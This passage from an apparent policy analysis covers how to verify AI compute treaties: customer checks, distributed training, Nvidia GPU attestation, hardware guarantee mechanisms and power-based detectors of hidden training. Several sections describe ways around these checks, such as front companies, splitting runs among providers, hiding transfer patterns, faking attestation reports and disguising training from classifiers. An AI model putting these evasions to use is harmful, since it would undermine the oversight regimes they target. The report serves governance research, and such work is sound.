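Banks have long had to identify their customers, and cloud operators can use the same methods. An operator can ask for a certificate of incorporation, look up directors and owners in a company register, compare the names with sanctions lists, and require payment from an account in the customer's name. If the documents are genuine, the operator knows which legal entity opened the account and pays for it.

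Checking a customer's documents does not establish who uses the chips. A consultancy registered in Singapore, with a local director and bank account, may pass its login details to a laboratory in Beijing, or resell computing time to a second company, which resells it to a third. The rule covers such "indirect" access, but the operator has a contract only with the consultancy. A company register may list a nominee who holds shares for someone else. A passport or certificate also does not show what the customer will compute.

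Technical evidence of a user's location is weaker than evidence of a chip's location, because a user has no built-in key to sign a ping with. A user in Beijing can work through a remotely controlled computer in Singapore, and the operator will measure a short delay to that computer. Login addresses, working hours and support requests may still reveal a careless customer's location, but a careful customer can fake or avoid all of these.

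Commercial limits on Chinese customers depend on the same checks. A week before BIS published its rule, Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that Nvidia's partners abroad had a quota of 51 percent non-Chinese business. If the quota is counted in chips, an operator with 10,000 of them could openly rent 4,900 to Chinese companies. If it rented another 1,000 to a Singapore company that secretly worked for a Chinese one, the true Chinese share would be 59 percent, but the operator's books would still show compliance.

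The rule depends on the operator's "knowledge". An operator is not allowed to ignore warning signs, but a well-built front company gives few, so a government that sets up front companies for a secret project would probably pass identity checks. The checks are best at stopping open rentals by large companies, which need a lot of computing and have reputations to protect. They also create a written record, so if an informant later exposes the consultancy, investigators can find out how many chips it used and for how long.

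### How a job moves between sites

Cloud customers usually do not choose individual machines. They submit a job, which consists of a package containing the program and the other software it needs, and a request for a number of chips. A program called a scheduler finds free machines that meet the request, copies the package to them and starts it. An operator with several sites can let the scheduler choose among them by price, free capacity or distance to users.

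To move a model that serves users, the operator loads a copy of the weights at the new site and then sends new prompts there. If both sites already have a copy, software can redirect the prompts in under a second. A training job takes longer to move. Its program regularly saves a checkpoint, a file with the weights and the running averages that guide the next adjustments. At a typical 14 bytes per weight, a checkpoint for a model with 100 billion weights is 1.4 terabytes. Transferring it over a link of 10 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) takes about 19 minutes, after which training can continue in another country.

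A declaration that a certain model runs in a certain building can therefore become false within half an hour. The scheduler's log would record the change, but the operator controls that log and could edit it. A verifier would want copies of the entries as they appear, from every site the scheduler can reach, and would have to compare them with evidence the operator cannot alter, such as each site's power use.

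The November rule partly accounts for this. BIS adds up computing across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator with ten linked sites therefore cannot give a Chinese tenant 700 H100s at each and treat every site as too small to count. The rule is less clear about a tenant that rents 700 chips from each of ten unconnected operators and links them itself. Morrison Foerster lists how BIS adds up sites as a key issue for companies to raise before the comment period ends on 19 January 2027.

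### Training across several sites

Such a tenant would run into the limits of the network, since chips in ordinary training combine their adjustments at every step. A model with 100 billion weights at 2 bytes each takes up 200 gigabytes, and an uncompressed set of adjustments is equally large. One transfer over a 10 Gbit/s link takes

200 × 8 / 10 = 160 seconds.

If a training step lasts 10 seconds, two sites that exchange adjustments after every step spend 160 seconds waiting for each 10 seconds of work. They do much better if each trains its own copy for many steps and they combine the results only occasionally:

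| Steps between exchanges | Computing | Exchange | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 s | 160 s | 6% |
| 10 | 100 s | 160 s | 38% |
| 100 | 1,000 s | 160 s | 86% |
| 500 | 5,000 s | 160 s | 97% |

Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the best-known method of this kind in *DiLoCo* (2023). Each site starts from the same weights and trains on its own share of the data. After a few hundred steps, it calculates how far its weights have moved from the starting point and sends the difference to the others. The sites average these differences, apply the result to the common starting point, and begin the next round from there. In experiments with small language models, eight groups that exchanged data 500 times less often did as well as groups that exchanged it at every step.

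The copies may diverge between exchanges, making their average worse than any of them would have been with constant contact. Distance can therefore both leave a developer's chips idle and reduce the learning from each operation.

The idle time has been manageable. In late 2024 the US company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, at sites on three continents. The chips spent 83 percent of the time computing, and 96 percent when all the sites were in the United States. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports a run with 72 billion weights over the ordinary internet, the largest of its type when it appeared, in which participants could join and leave freely. Each round had about 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were idle for between 5 and 6 percent of the time. Communication was this short because participants sent only a small, compressed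 part of each difference. The finished model performed about as well as models trained in one place with similar amounts of computing, but those models used different data, so the comparison can't establish whether training over the internet reduced learning.

Covenant-72B was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. At the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, the run took roughly 5 × 10^23 operations. That is about a sixth of DeepSeek-V3's total and half the threshold at which the MIRI draft would ban training, but the draft would still require a declaration and the inspectors' approval for a run of this size.

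Companies with their own fibre have gone much further. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes training across several data centres at once, with chips in groups of 8,960. The chips spent 93.4 percent of the time computing, and the rest includes time lost to faults. A 1,600 Gbit/s link would cut the 160-second transfer to one second, so tenants on ordinary connections need to keep exchanges rare more than a large company or a state does. But a state that laid such cables between secret sites would give intelligence services something else to look for.

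Reinforcement learning is even easier to spread across scattered machines. Prime Intellect used it in 2025 to improve an existing model with 32 billion weights, and published the result as INTELLECT-2. Scattered machines generated attempts at mathematical and programming problems, and a central group of chips adjusted the weights. The scattered machines occasionally needed a fresh copy of the weights but sent back only text and scores. This weakens Scher and Thiergart's proposal to prevent training by limiting chips to slow links, because generating the attempts often takes much of the computing, and the attempts are texts short enough to send over such links.

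### Runs divided among providers

A developer can stay below the US threshold by splitting its computing among several providers. Bank customers sometimes do the same with a large deposit, to stay below the amount that a bank must report, which US law calls "structuring". Ten unconnected providers, each renting out 700 H100s, could together perform 10^25 operations in about five weeks, if the chips ran at half their peak speed and lost about 5 percent of the time to communication. Each provider would see only a tenth of the operations and a customer below the threshold.

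Seferis and Fist argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible* (2025) that splitting a run in this way may not hide it. The parts have to work together, which leaves traces. In the example above, if the accounts exchanged data every 500 steps, each would send and receive 200 gigabytes about every 86 minutes. All ten would pause at the same moments, nearly 600 times in five weeks. If one site broke down, the others might wait for it. Unrelated customers would almost never show such a pattern by chance.

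No single provider can see it, though, so the argument depends on somebody collecting and comparing the providers' records. If the developer uses its own name everywhere, an office only has to add up the monthly totals it receives. If the developer uses ten front companies, the office also needs the times and sizes of data transfers, and perhaps their destination addresses. Competing cloud companies may be unwilling to share such details about their customers, and some countries' privacy laws may forbid it.

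A developer that expects this comparison can also make the traces harder to detect. It can send the differences gradually while the chips keep working, which removes the pauses and turns each burst into a steady flow of about 0.3 Gbit/s. Compressing the differences a hundredfold shrinks each exchange to 2 gigabytes. The developer can also route the data through other rented servers so that the ten sites never contact one another directly. The amount of computing is harder to disguise, because every provider has to bill for it. An office looking for divided runs would therefore do best to start with customers who rent hundreds of chips for weeks, then use the traffic to decide which of them to investigate together.

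Even that approach misses computation at providers that do not report. If three of the ten were in countries outside the agreement, the office could find at most 70 percent of the computation, and a developer could choose such providers to hide more of its work. A government that trains models in its own data centres has no outside provider to report it, so a verifier would need evidence from the chips or the buildings that house them.

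## Attestation in Nvidia's chips: proving what software a processor has loaded

Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs can supply some of that evidence themselves. They can produce an attestation, which is a signed statement containing the chip's identity and the hashes of the software it started with. This could help a verifier check that the chip is genuine, that it loaded certain software, and that the software obeys the agreement. If the verifier trusts the chip's maker, cryptography can establish the first claim and much of the second. To check the third, somebody has to examine the software and know which data it processes and for how long.

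### A feature made for cloud customers

A hospital that analyses patient records on rented GPUs would normally expose those records to the data centre's operator. A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that shields code and data from the machine's owner and can attest to what code and data it holds. Intel and AMD build such environments into their server CPUs. These CPUs encrypt the memory of a virtual machine (software that behaves like a separate computer), so the operator sees only scrambled data.

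Nvidia extended this protection to GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Nvidia publishes few details, so *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) pieces together how it works from patents, talks and original experiments. The GPU's protection works only alongside a protected virtual machine on the CPU. The two processors encrypt the data they exchange, and a firewall blocks the rest of the server from most of the GPU's memory.

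Nvidia's product protects a customer from the operator of the chips. Under a treaty, one state may be both customer and operator, and the verifier is the outsider. The shielding then keeps that state's secrets from the verifier, who has only the attestation to rely on.

### How a GPU produces a signed report

Attestation on an H100 has seven steps:

1. At manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique secret key into the chip and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
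2. When the chip starts, a program that nobody can alter checks Nvidia's signature on the first piece of firmware, the low-level software that runs on the chip's own controllers. Each stage then checks the next before starting it.
3. The chip hashes its firmware and security settings. It also derives a second key, the attestation key, partly from these measurements.
4. The verifier sends a fresh random number, as in a location check.
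5. The chip returns the random number and 64 records, most importantly the hashes, and signs them with the attestation key.
6. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates from the attestation key to Nvidia's root certificate, and asks an online service whether Nvidia has revoked any of them.
7. The verifier downloads Nvidia's list of approved values for that version of the software and compares it with the records. A single mismatch means that the chip is not in the expected state.

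The startup check in step 2 blocks firmware that Nvidia never signed, but it would allow an old, signed version with a known flaw. In step 7, the verifier can use the signed report to see which version is running and reject a flawed one.

Customers usually go through these steps before they entrust a machine with anything valuable. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes sending the key that decrypts a model only after the machine has passed, and calls the check "typically a one-time startup event". That is enough for a customer who wants to protect a model, but it does not stop a state that has an unencrypted copy from running it on a machine that nobody checks.

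A treaty verifier would have to repeat the check because the owner can switch off the protected mode, although the change takes effect only when the GPU resets. The owner could pass one check, reset the chip, run something else and return to the approved state before the next check. If the checks came at random times, once an hour on average, a chip that left the approved state for six hours would have about a 1 in 400 chance of not being checked during that time.

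### From firmware to weights

The chip's signature covers only some of the software the chip has loaded. Between the firmware and the model are the driver, which is the part of the server's operating system that passes work to the GPU, and the program, which is the code that trains or runs the model.

In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a user reports that a GPU still passed verification after they loaded a modified driver. According to the reply, the GPU measures the firmware that the driver loads onto it, but Nvidia's attestation does not check the driver directly. The CPU has to check the driver as part of its own attestation of the virtual machine. This is a serious gap for a verifier who sees only the GPU's report, because an altered driver could give the GPU extra work without changing any of the hashes.

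Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists what a verifier learns from a successful check, including the hardware model, the driver and startup firmware versions, whether secure startup is on and whether debugging is off. It has no entry for the program or the model weights.

| Layer | What can measure it | In the GPU's report? |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware and security settings | The GPU | Yes, as hashes |
| Driver | The CPU, as part of the virtual machine | Version number only |
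| Program | The CPU, or software it has already measured | No |
| Weights | The program, by hashing the file as it loads | No |

Engineers can extend the chain to the weights. The CPU would attest to a virtual machine containing a known driver and a small loading program, and the loader would hash each weights file and reject any that the prover had not registered. But the verifier also needs to know what the loader does. If its code is secret, the verifier can tell from the hash in the report only that the same code is running as last time. The two sides could solve this by publishing the loader, since it need not contain anything valuable.

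The training program is harder to publish, and the weights it produces change at every step. An attested program could sign the hashes of its input data and output weights. Without a signed record linking the two, a weights file may come from undeclared training even if it carries valid signatures from everyone who handled it. According to *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026), outsiders cannot recompute a trained model and compare hashes to detect tampering.

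Even a complete chain would not settle the third claim. An approved program can train a model with 10^23 operations or, if it runs ten times as long, with the 10^24 that the MIRI draft forbids. A chatbot's code and weights have the same hashes whether its users ask about recipes or about breaking into a power grid. The parties could agree on a list of permitted programs and use the protected environment for confidential safety tests of registered models. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected simple versions of such tests soon, but doubted that existing chips could resist a well-funded state. Secure processors have a history of weaknesses against attackers with physical access, and Nvidia's design is not meant to stop an owner who opens the chip's package.

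### Eight GPUs, then seventy-two

The survey *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) names scale as the main limit of attestation on Nvidia's chips. It states, citing a 2025 paper, that the protected mode does not yet support work across several GPUs. Nvidia's documentation shows that this claim was already out of date.

Nvidia's Hopper generation has a mode that protects eight GPUs and the four switches between them as one group, and attestation covers the switches as well as the GPUs. Nvidia left the links between the GPUs unencrypted to make them faster, and the release notes limit the mode to one air-cooled server layout. The next generation, Blackwell, also supports groups of up to eight GPUs, with encrypted links. The Vera Rubin NVL72 joins 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in one rack, and Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises protection at that scale. Nvidia announced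 the feature in January 2026, with systems due from the second half of the year (CRN Asia, *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*, 2026). Its product page now describes the rack as in full production.

Eight GPUs are enough to run many large models, so a verifier could already ask for attestation of a good deal of inference. Large training runs would be harder to attest because they need many more chips. A group of 72 chips as fast as an H100 would take almost 11 months to perform 10^24 operations at half their peak speed. Rubin chips are faster, but the biggest training runs still use tens of thousands of GPUs, and a cluster of 10,000 would fill 139 racks of 72.

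The verifier of such a cluster would receive about 10,000 reports from GPUs and 5,000 from CPUs, as well as reports from switches and network cards. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes a similar procedure for those devices. Even if every report were genuine, reports that are supposed to come from the same server might come from different ones. For example, a prover could submit a report from a CPU running an approved program in place of one from a server whose own CPU was running something else. At a conference in June, Nvidia engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) presented the company's approach to protecting work across several servers. They said the industry still has to solve several problems, including how to bind separate components into one trusted system to prevent such relays and substitutions.

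Protection slows inference only slightly. Nvidia ran a model with 397 billion weights on Blackwell chips with protection on and off. Protection reduced the output per GPU by 1 to 7.5 percent, depending on the length of the prompts and the number of simultaneous requests. The average loss was about 5 percent with short prompts and 3 percent with long ones. Nvidia advertises 98 percent of normal performance, which is near the better end of its own results. Parties to a treaty could tolerate any of these losses. Training could slow down more because it moves far more data between chips.

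*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, which keeps most of the work outside the protected environment because a large model does not fit inside one. The system divides a training run into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model and a few steps. The operator trains at full speed on ordinary GPUs and hands over hashes of the intermediate results at the edges of every block. Later the customer picks blocks at random, and an attested CPU environment recomputes them and compares the results, allowing for small rounding differences. The customer never sees the weights. A verifier could use this method to check a declared run on chips without attestation, but it wouldn't reveal a second, undeclared run.

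### Recognising a chip without Nvidia's key

Many rental GPUs offer no attestation. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) tried to identify these GPUs by their physical layout. A GPU contains many small processing units, and the distance from each unit to each part of the memory affects how long a memory request takes. Their program, which an ordinary customer can run, measures these delays and condenses them into a table. A certificate ties the table to hashes of the program and its settings.

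Alpay and Alpay tested five rented GPUs. On one, an RTX 5090 under full load for six hours, the typical delay varied by only 0.09 clock cycles, and every later map correlated with the first at more than 0.9997. The program also distinguished that chip from an RTX PRO 6000 without error. Those are different products, so this result does not show that the program can distinguish two chips of the same model. For that, Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research.

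The delays also revealed the type of chip. An older V100 has a single memory system, and its delays showed no pattern. A B200 consists of two pieces of silicon in one package. Its 148 processing units fell into two groups of 74, and reaching memory on the other piece took about 30 cycles longer. An operator who charged for a B200 and supplied a V100 would therefore have trouble hiding the substitution. The certificate can also include timings of signals to servers at known places, which put the B200 within 44 km of its claimed site.

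This is useful to a customer who suspects an operator of saving money, but it is much weaker against a state. The verifier checks that the numbers in the certificate are consistent with one another, which doesn't require a GPU. A state that controls the whole machine could send stored or invented delays, and the verifier could not detect this from the hashes. The Alpays limit their guarantees to cooperative hosts. The method also provides no evidence for the second and third claims, because a chip's layout is the same whatever software it runs.

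### What designers could add to the hardware

A list of approved software does not limit how much computing that software does, so several proposals would have the hardware count or restrict that computing. Researchers call such features hardware-enabled mechanisms.

The simplest is a meter. An H100 already counts its operations, memory accesses and traffic with other chips, so that programmers can find faults. Ansari considers these counters the cheapest basis for metering and the weakest against a dishonest owner, because firmware can reach them and nobody built them to resist tampering. A protected meter would need new silicon, though little of it. One design by James Petrie, a researcher on AI hardware, spreads 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they take up at most

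10,000 × 40,000 / 80,000,000,000 = 0.5 percent

of an H100's transistors. Each block controls some essential circuit and stops it when a permitted amount of use runs out.

A meter can thus enforce a licence that expires after a set number of operations. Suppose each licence allowed one H100 to perform 10^21 operations. At half its peak speed, the chip would need a new licence after about 23 days, and a cluster with 100 licences could not exceed 10^23 operations without getting more. In a RAND scheme that Ansari describes, a chip without a valid licence keeps running at 1 percent of its normal performance. There is a commercial precedent, since Intel already sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock later. But these licences would limit inference as much as training, and a country with millions of chatbot users would need a great many of them.

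Another proposal would build into the chips a link limit like the one Scher and Thiergart suggest for a data centre's cables. Data would leave an approved group of chips at less than 1 gigabyte per second. This would prevent ordinary training across groups, but not the methods that companies have developed for training across distant sites. In the earlier example of a model with 100 billion weights, one exchange of adjustments at that speed takes 200 seconds. Groups that exchanged them only every 500 steps, or 5,000 seconds, would still spend 96 percent of their time computing. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, suggest a more modest use for controlled links. If chips encrypted the traffic between them, a verifier could establish which chips had worked together, and so test a claim about the size of a run.

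### A secure processor in a sealed case

The most ambitious design, proposed in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), combines all of these functions. It would seal an AI chip and its memory in a case with a second, simpler chip, the guarantee processor. All data and instructions would pass through this processor, which could record, encrypt or block them. One guarantee processor might also serve several AI chips in the same case.

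The guarantee processors in a data centre would compare and combine their records. A verifier could then receive a signed statement that a model took fewer than a set number of operations to train, without learning the exact number or anything about the code. The processors could also encrypt a finished model so that it ran only on other approved devices. No current attestation system offers either function at the scale of a cluster.

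The case protects the records from the chip's owner. If someone tries to open the case, a separate circuit erases the secret key, and the chip can no longer sign anything. Petrie and colleagues also describe an optional harsher response, in which the circuit permanently disables the AI chip by burning out microscopic fuses. They keep this circuit apart from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

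Ansari argues that a treaty needs tamper evidence more than it needs a perfectly secure case. A tamper-evident seal shows that someone has opened a container, because the owner cannot repair or hide the break. Nuclear inspectors use such seals because they return to check them. Tamper evidence would also suit AI chips if inspectors visited regularly, since a state that opened a case would have only the months until the next visit before inspectors found out. A verifier who relied only on remote reports would need a case that reacts to tampering on its own.

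The guarantee processor could also enforce rules, but this raises a political problem. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the processor might block the AI chip unless the processor regularly installs an approved update, for example every three months. The power to approve updates could go to anyone from the chip's owner to a set of governments. If the US and Chinese governments both had to approve each update, either could shut down the other's data centres within three months by refusing. If only the owner's government had to approve, it could change the rules at will. Petrie and colleagues discuss a partial remedy, a list of permitted workloads that nobody could later forbid. A processor that only reported, without enforcing rules, would avoid the problem.

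Ansari also identifies two engineering problems. The guarantee processor is a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much passing all of a chip's data through it would slow the chip. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early versions to offer less security and simpler rules.

| Mechanism | What exists in 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
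| Signed report on firmware | In Nvidia's chips since Hopper | Routine coverage of programs, weights and whole clusters |
| Metering | Counters for finding faults | Protected counters, in new chips |
| Limits on links | Operators can restrict cables outside the chips | Chips that enforce a limit themselves |
| Expiring licences | Commercial locks on processor features | Versions that resist a state, in new chips |
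| Guarantee processor in a sealed case | Designs | A tested product, for new or perhaps existing chips |

### How long replacement would take

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and another four years to get them into enough of the world's chips. If work began in earnest at the end of 2026, enough chips would have them between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. The MIRI draft assumes that algorithms improve threefold each year. At that rate, developers would by then need between 1/400 and 1/6,500 of today's computation to reach the same ability. Limits based on today's thresholds would be too high, so a meter's limits would have to be adjustable.

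Old chips would also stay in use. Their share of the world's computing capacity falls quickly as companies add new chips, but for a treaty with a fixed limit, what matters is how many remain. One percent of the 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch AI's count is 202,000, nearly twice Epoch's estimate for Horinger. Inspectors would have to collect, seal or watch the old chips for as long as they worked.

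Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one form of the guarantee processor in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. That would avoid the wait for a new generation of chips, though inspectors would still have to visit every site to install it. Ansari quotes a warning from Petrie and colleagues that a high standard of physical security could take several years to reach. A quick retrofit would therefore probably depend on seals and frequent visits at first.

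Chip production is now so concentrated that a few governments could require a new feature in almost every advanced AI chip. Ansari expects this concentration to weaken over roughly the time that development would take, so delay could also make the requirement harder to impose.

### Why a rival would doubt the chip

Each step of Nvidia's attestation depends on Nvidia, which creates the keys, signs the certificates and firmware, and runs the online services that supply revocations and approved values. An American customer may accept this, but between rival states, the doubts about keys that affect location checks also apply to the whole attestation report. A second verifier does not necessarily help. In one current arrangement, Intel checks the CPU's virtual machine and Nvidia checks the GPU, but both companies are subject to US law.

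Outsiders can't examine much of the design. Gu and colleagues could read source code only for the driver's kernel module. Nvidia's patents and one of its presentations name different controllers inside the chip as the source of the signed report, and the researchers could not establish which was right. They also scanned about four million positions in the chip's control registers with the protection on. The firewall hid nearly all of them, but 1,042 still returned values, and Nvidia publishes no full account of what those are for. These findings aren't evidence of a backdoor, but an inspector could not rule one out by reading the documentation.

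Baker and colleagues describe several ways a hostile designer could exploit its position. A designer can normally sign firmware updates and could abuse that authority, so the parties would need a secure way to revoke its key. It could also put a backdoor in the agreed design, so that a factory following the design exactly would produce a compromised chip. More crudely, it could understate a chip's speed. If 10,000 declared chips were each 20 percent faster than specified, the owner would have the equivalent of 2,000 extra chips, which a verifier would miss even if it accounted for every declared hour. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing new chips with known ones, or removing a chip's layers and scanning the circuits to calculate its true speed.

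A state that merely uses a rival's chips has a different fear, that they will spy on it or stop working. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a slower chip Nvidia designed to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited American proposals for tracking exported chips. Nvidia denied the allegation, but this could not settle the matter because a company can hardly prove that a chip with tens of billions of transistors has no hidden function. CSIS sees the dispute as an early example of the distrust that built-in controls can cause, and expects chipmakers in Europe and Israel to present themselves as neutral alternatives. Whatever the regulator's motives, the episode suggests that Beijing would distrust a treaty that relied on Nvidia's signatures.

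Testing the finished product resolves only some of these doubts. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for buyers to test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery. They should confirm that the server cannot read protected memory, that attestation produces valid signatures and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. Such tests catch security features that do not work, but they would miss a backdoor that stays inactive until it receives a secret signal.

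*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways of checking a chip from its design to the end of production, and concludes that no single technique gives sufficient protection. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which proposes a design that needs no jointly trusted chip, lists some of the reasons. A circuit block bought from another company may contain hidden functions. A saboteur can change the chemical treatment of a few transistors, or swap a whole piece of silicon inside the package. An update cannot fix any of these once the chip is in use.

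Ilhan and colleagues recommend several layers of checks, neutral bodies to carry them out, and the most effort on the chips whose failure would do the most damage. The guarantee processor suits this advice better than the GPU does, because it can be much simpler, Petrie and colleagues want its whole design to be public, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) allows for different parties to make the processor and the case. With one processor for every eight GPUs, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would need 12,500 processors. Inspectors from both sides could pick 300 of these at random and take them apart. If 1 percent of the processors had been altered, the sample would include at least one altered processor about 95 percent of the time, but the inspectors would still have to recognise the alteration.

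## Power and telemetry experiments: telling training from other work

The current flowing into a chip changes with the work the chip does. An inspector can measure it from outside, without relying on the manufacturer's keys or the prover's software. In 2026, researchers published three experiments that used this current, or similar readings from a chip's own sensors, to tell training from other work. Their detectors caught nearly all ordinary training and most disguised training, but the tests were mostly on single chips. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, a detector that rarely gave a false alarm on any one chip could still produce thousands of false alarms every hour.

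### Why training leaves a trace

In inference, data passes through a model's layers once to produce an answer. Engineers call this a forward pass. Training begins with a forward pass and adds two steps. The chip calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, in a backward pass that takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, and then updates the weights. For the same amount of text, training therefore takes about three times as much computing and energy as inference. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) regard this as a basic constraint on cheating, because a cheat can spread the energy use over time but cannot avoid it.

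But an inspector cannot identify training just by looking for chips that draw three times as much power, because a busy chip may run close to its power limit whatever the work. Training then takes longer instead of drawing more power. The ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic is also unreliable. In tests on an H100, Rahman and Tajdari found that 101 of 286 non-training setups had a ratio typical of training.

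The pattern over time is more useful. According to *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026), the weight update distinguishes training most clearly. The current drops briefly during the update at every training step, because the chip spends most of that time moving weights in and out of memory instead of calculating.

Training on a large cluster gives power use another rhythm, because all the chips compute and then pause together to exchange their adjustments to the model. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) puts the computing phase at 55 to 80 percent of each cycle. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a power supply that smooths these swings, gives the example of a 50,000-GPU job that might draw 35 megawatts (MW) while computing and 7 MW during the pauses. Inference for many users has no such shared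 rhythm, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

### Recognising training or checking the declaration

Scher and Thiergart describe two ways to use such patterns. In the first, the verifier runs many permitted and forbidden workloads on its own chips, records them, and trains a program called a classifier to tell the two kinds apart. It then uses the classifier on recordings from the prover's chips. The prover has to allow the sensor but does not have to show anyone its code. The classifier may fail if the prover uses different chips or software, or disguises its work in a way the verifier has not thought of.

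The alternative is to record only the declared work, on the prover's own chips, and later flag anything that differs from it. A cheat then has to imitate a particular permitted workload, which is harder than just not looking like training. But this method requires much more access. Inspectors must see enough of the code to be sure the chips are running the declared work during the recording, and they must return whenever the prover introduces a new type of workload. Because the inspectors would learn valuable secrets, Scher and Thiergart suggest they might have to live on site, with limited contact with their own country.

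As a compromise, Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier record the permitted work on its own hardware. This keeps inspectors away from the prover's machines during the recording, but the verifier again has to assume that its chips behave like the prover's.

### Two classifiers

Nvidia's chips constantly report measurements of their own operation, known as telemetry. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine of these measurements once a second: how busy the processor and memory were, how much memory was in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic to and from the rest of the computer. They did this on nine types of GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of their 1,404 runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining.

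Their classifier was a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees to classify each recording. It correctly distinguished training from other work in 98.2 percent of 30-second recordings, and wrongly classed about 3 percent of the other work as training. It was almost as accurate on five-second recordings. When Rahman and Tajdari trained the classifier on eight types of GPU and tested it on the ninth, it was right at least 99.4 percent of the time on ordinary work. That is encouraging for a verifier who cannot obtain the prover's chips, but they tested only Nvidia chips, not Huawei's.

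Rahman and Tajdari then ran five rounds in which they invented ways to disguise training and improved the classifier in response. Once the classifier had examples of a disguise, it caught that disguise every time. To test it on unfamiliar disguises, they withheld one family at a time from its training data. The detection rate was at least 90 percent for 15 of the 20 families, but only 42.6 percent in the worst case, in which the cheater knew how an earlier version of the classifier worked.

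Gargiulo and Kulp measured current directly by clamping a Rogowski probe, a loop that picks up changes in current, around the power cables of one H200. They took about ten million readings a second. Their 930 ordinary recordings, each five seconds long, covered 17 open models with 4 to 21 billion weights and 25 non-AI workloads. A random forest sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. Accuracy was still almost 95 percent with only one reading in 256, so a verifier could use a much slower sensor.

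They also made 680 recordings of training under four disguises. When they withheld one disguise at a time, the classifier caught at least 99 percent of training under three of them, and between 48 and 88 percent under the fourth. Adding a rule that checks for the brief drop in current during a weight update raised the lowest rate to at least 98 percent. The disguises also made training 28 to 69 percent slower in the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp measured the slowdown.

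The added rule is promising because it depends on a step that training needs, not on a list of known tricks. The main classifier is less dependable on new recordings. Kimpson later fitted two versions of it to Gargiulo and Kulp's data and applied them to his own recordings from the same type of GPU (*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, 2026). The version fitted without examples of disguises completely missed one of three hidden training runs. The version fitted with them caught all three, but it also classed every recording of a chip reading users' prompts as training. Differences in the measuring equipment may explain part of this, but a verifier could not have known in advance which error to expect.

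### A detector that learns only from permitted work

Kimpson's own detector is the first test of the other approach with a sensor outside the chip. He recorded the current drawn by one H200 for 23.4 hours. The declared work was reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle. Reading a prompt keeps the processor busy, while generating an answer depends more on memory speed, so the two look different even though both are inference.

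The detector, called an isolation forest, learned only from this declared work. It makes random cuts through the data and counts how many it needs to separate one recording from all the others. An unusual recording needs few cuts and gets a high score. Kimpson set a threshold using separate recordings of declared work, so that 5 percent of them scored above it. Every second, the detector scored the latest five seconds of current, and it started an alarm when three out of five successive scores were above the threshold.

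On the test day, Kimpson inserted episodes of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, into declared inference. The monitor caught all 188 episodes that he could score. An alarm was already on when 47 of them began, and the median delay for the other 141 was 3 seconds. In separate recordings, where the training was disguised in five different ways, the detector flagged at least 99.9 percent of it.

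A classifier that had learned from examples of training on the same chip also caught all 188 episodes. Kimpson's method needed no examples of forbidden work, and it gave no false alarms in 28 minutes of declared inference (generating answers), while the classifier gave three.

An alarm from Kimpson's detector means only that the chip is doing something undeclared. When he ran ordinary calculations unrelated to AI, the monitor was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time. It also flagged a program that went through all the steps of training but discarded every update, so no model improved. A treaty could deal with this by requiring a declaration for every workload. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads to questions but is not yet proof of a violation.

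The recordings also have to cover normal variation. One of Kimpson's references, about four minutes recorded on a single day, flagged 29 percent of the same declared work on other days. His main reference, which included several days, flagged under 1 percent of declared inference on the test day.

### False alarms at 100,000 chips

Kimpson's monitor gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. If every chip in a large data centre behaved the same way, the verifier would receive

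100,000 / 8.8 ≈ 11,400 false alarms per hour,

or about 270,000 a day. No inspectorate could look into so many.

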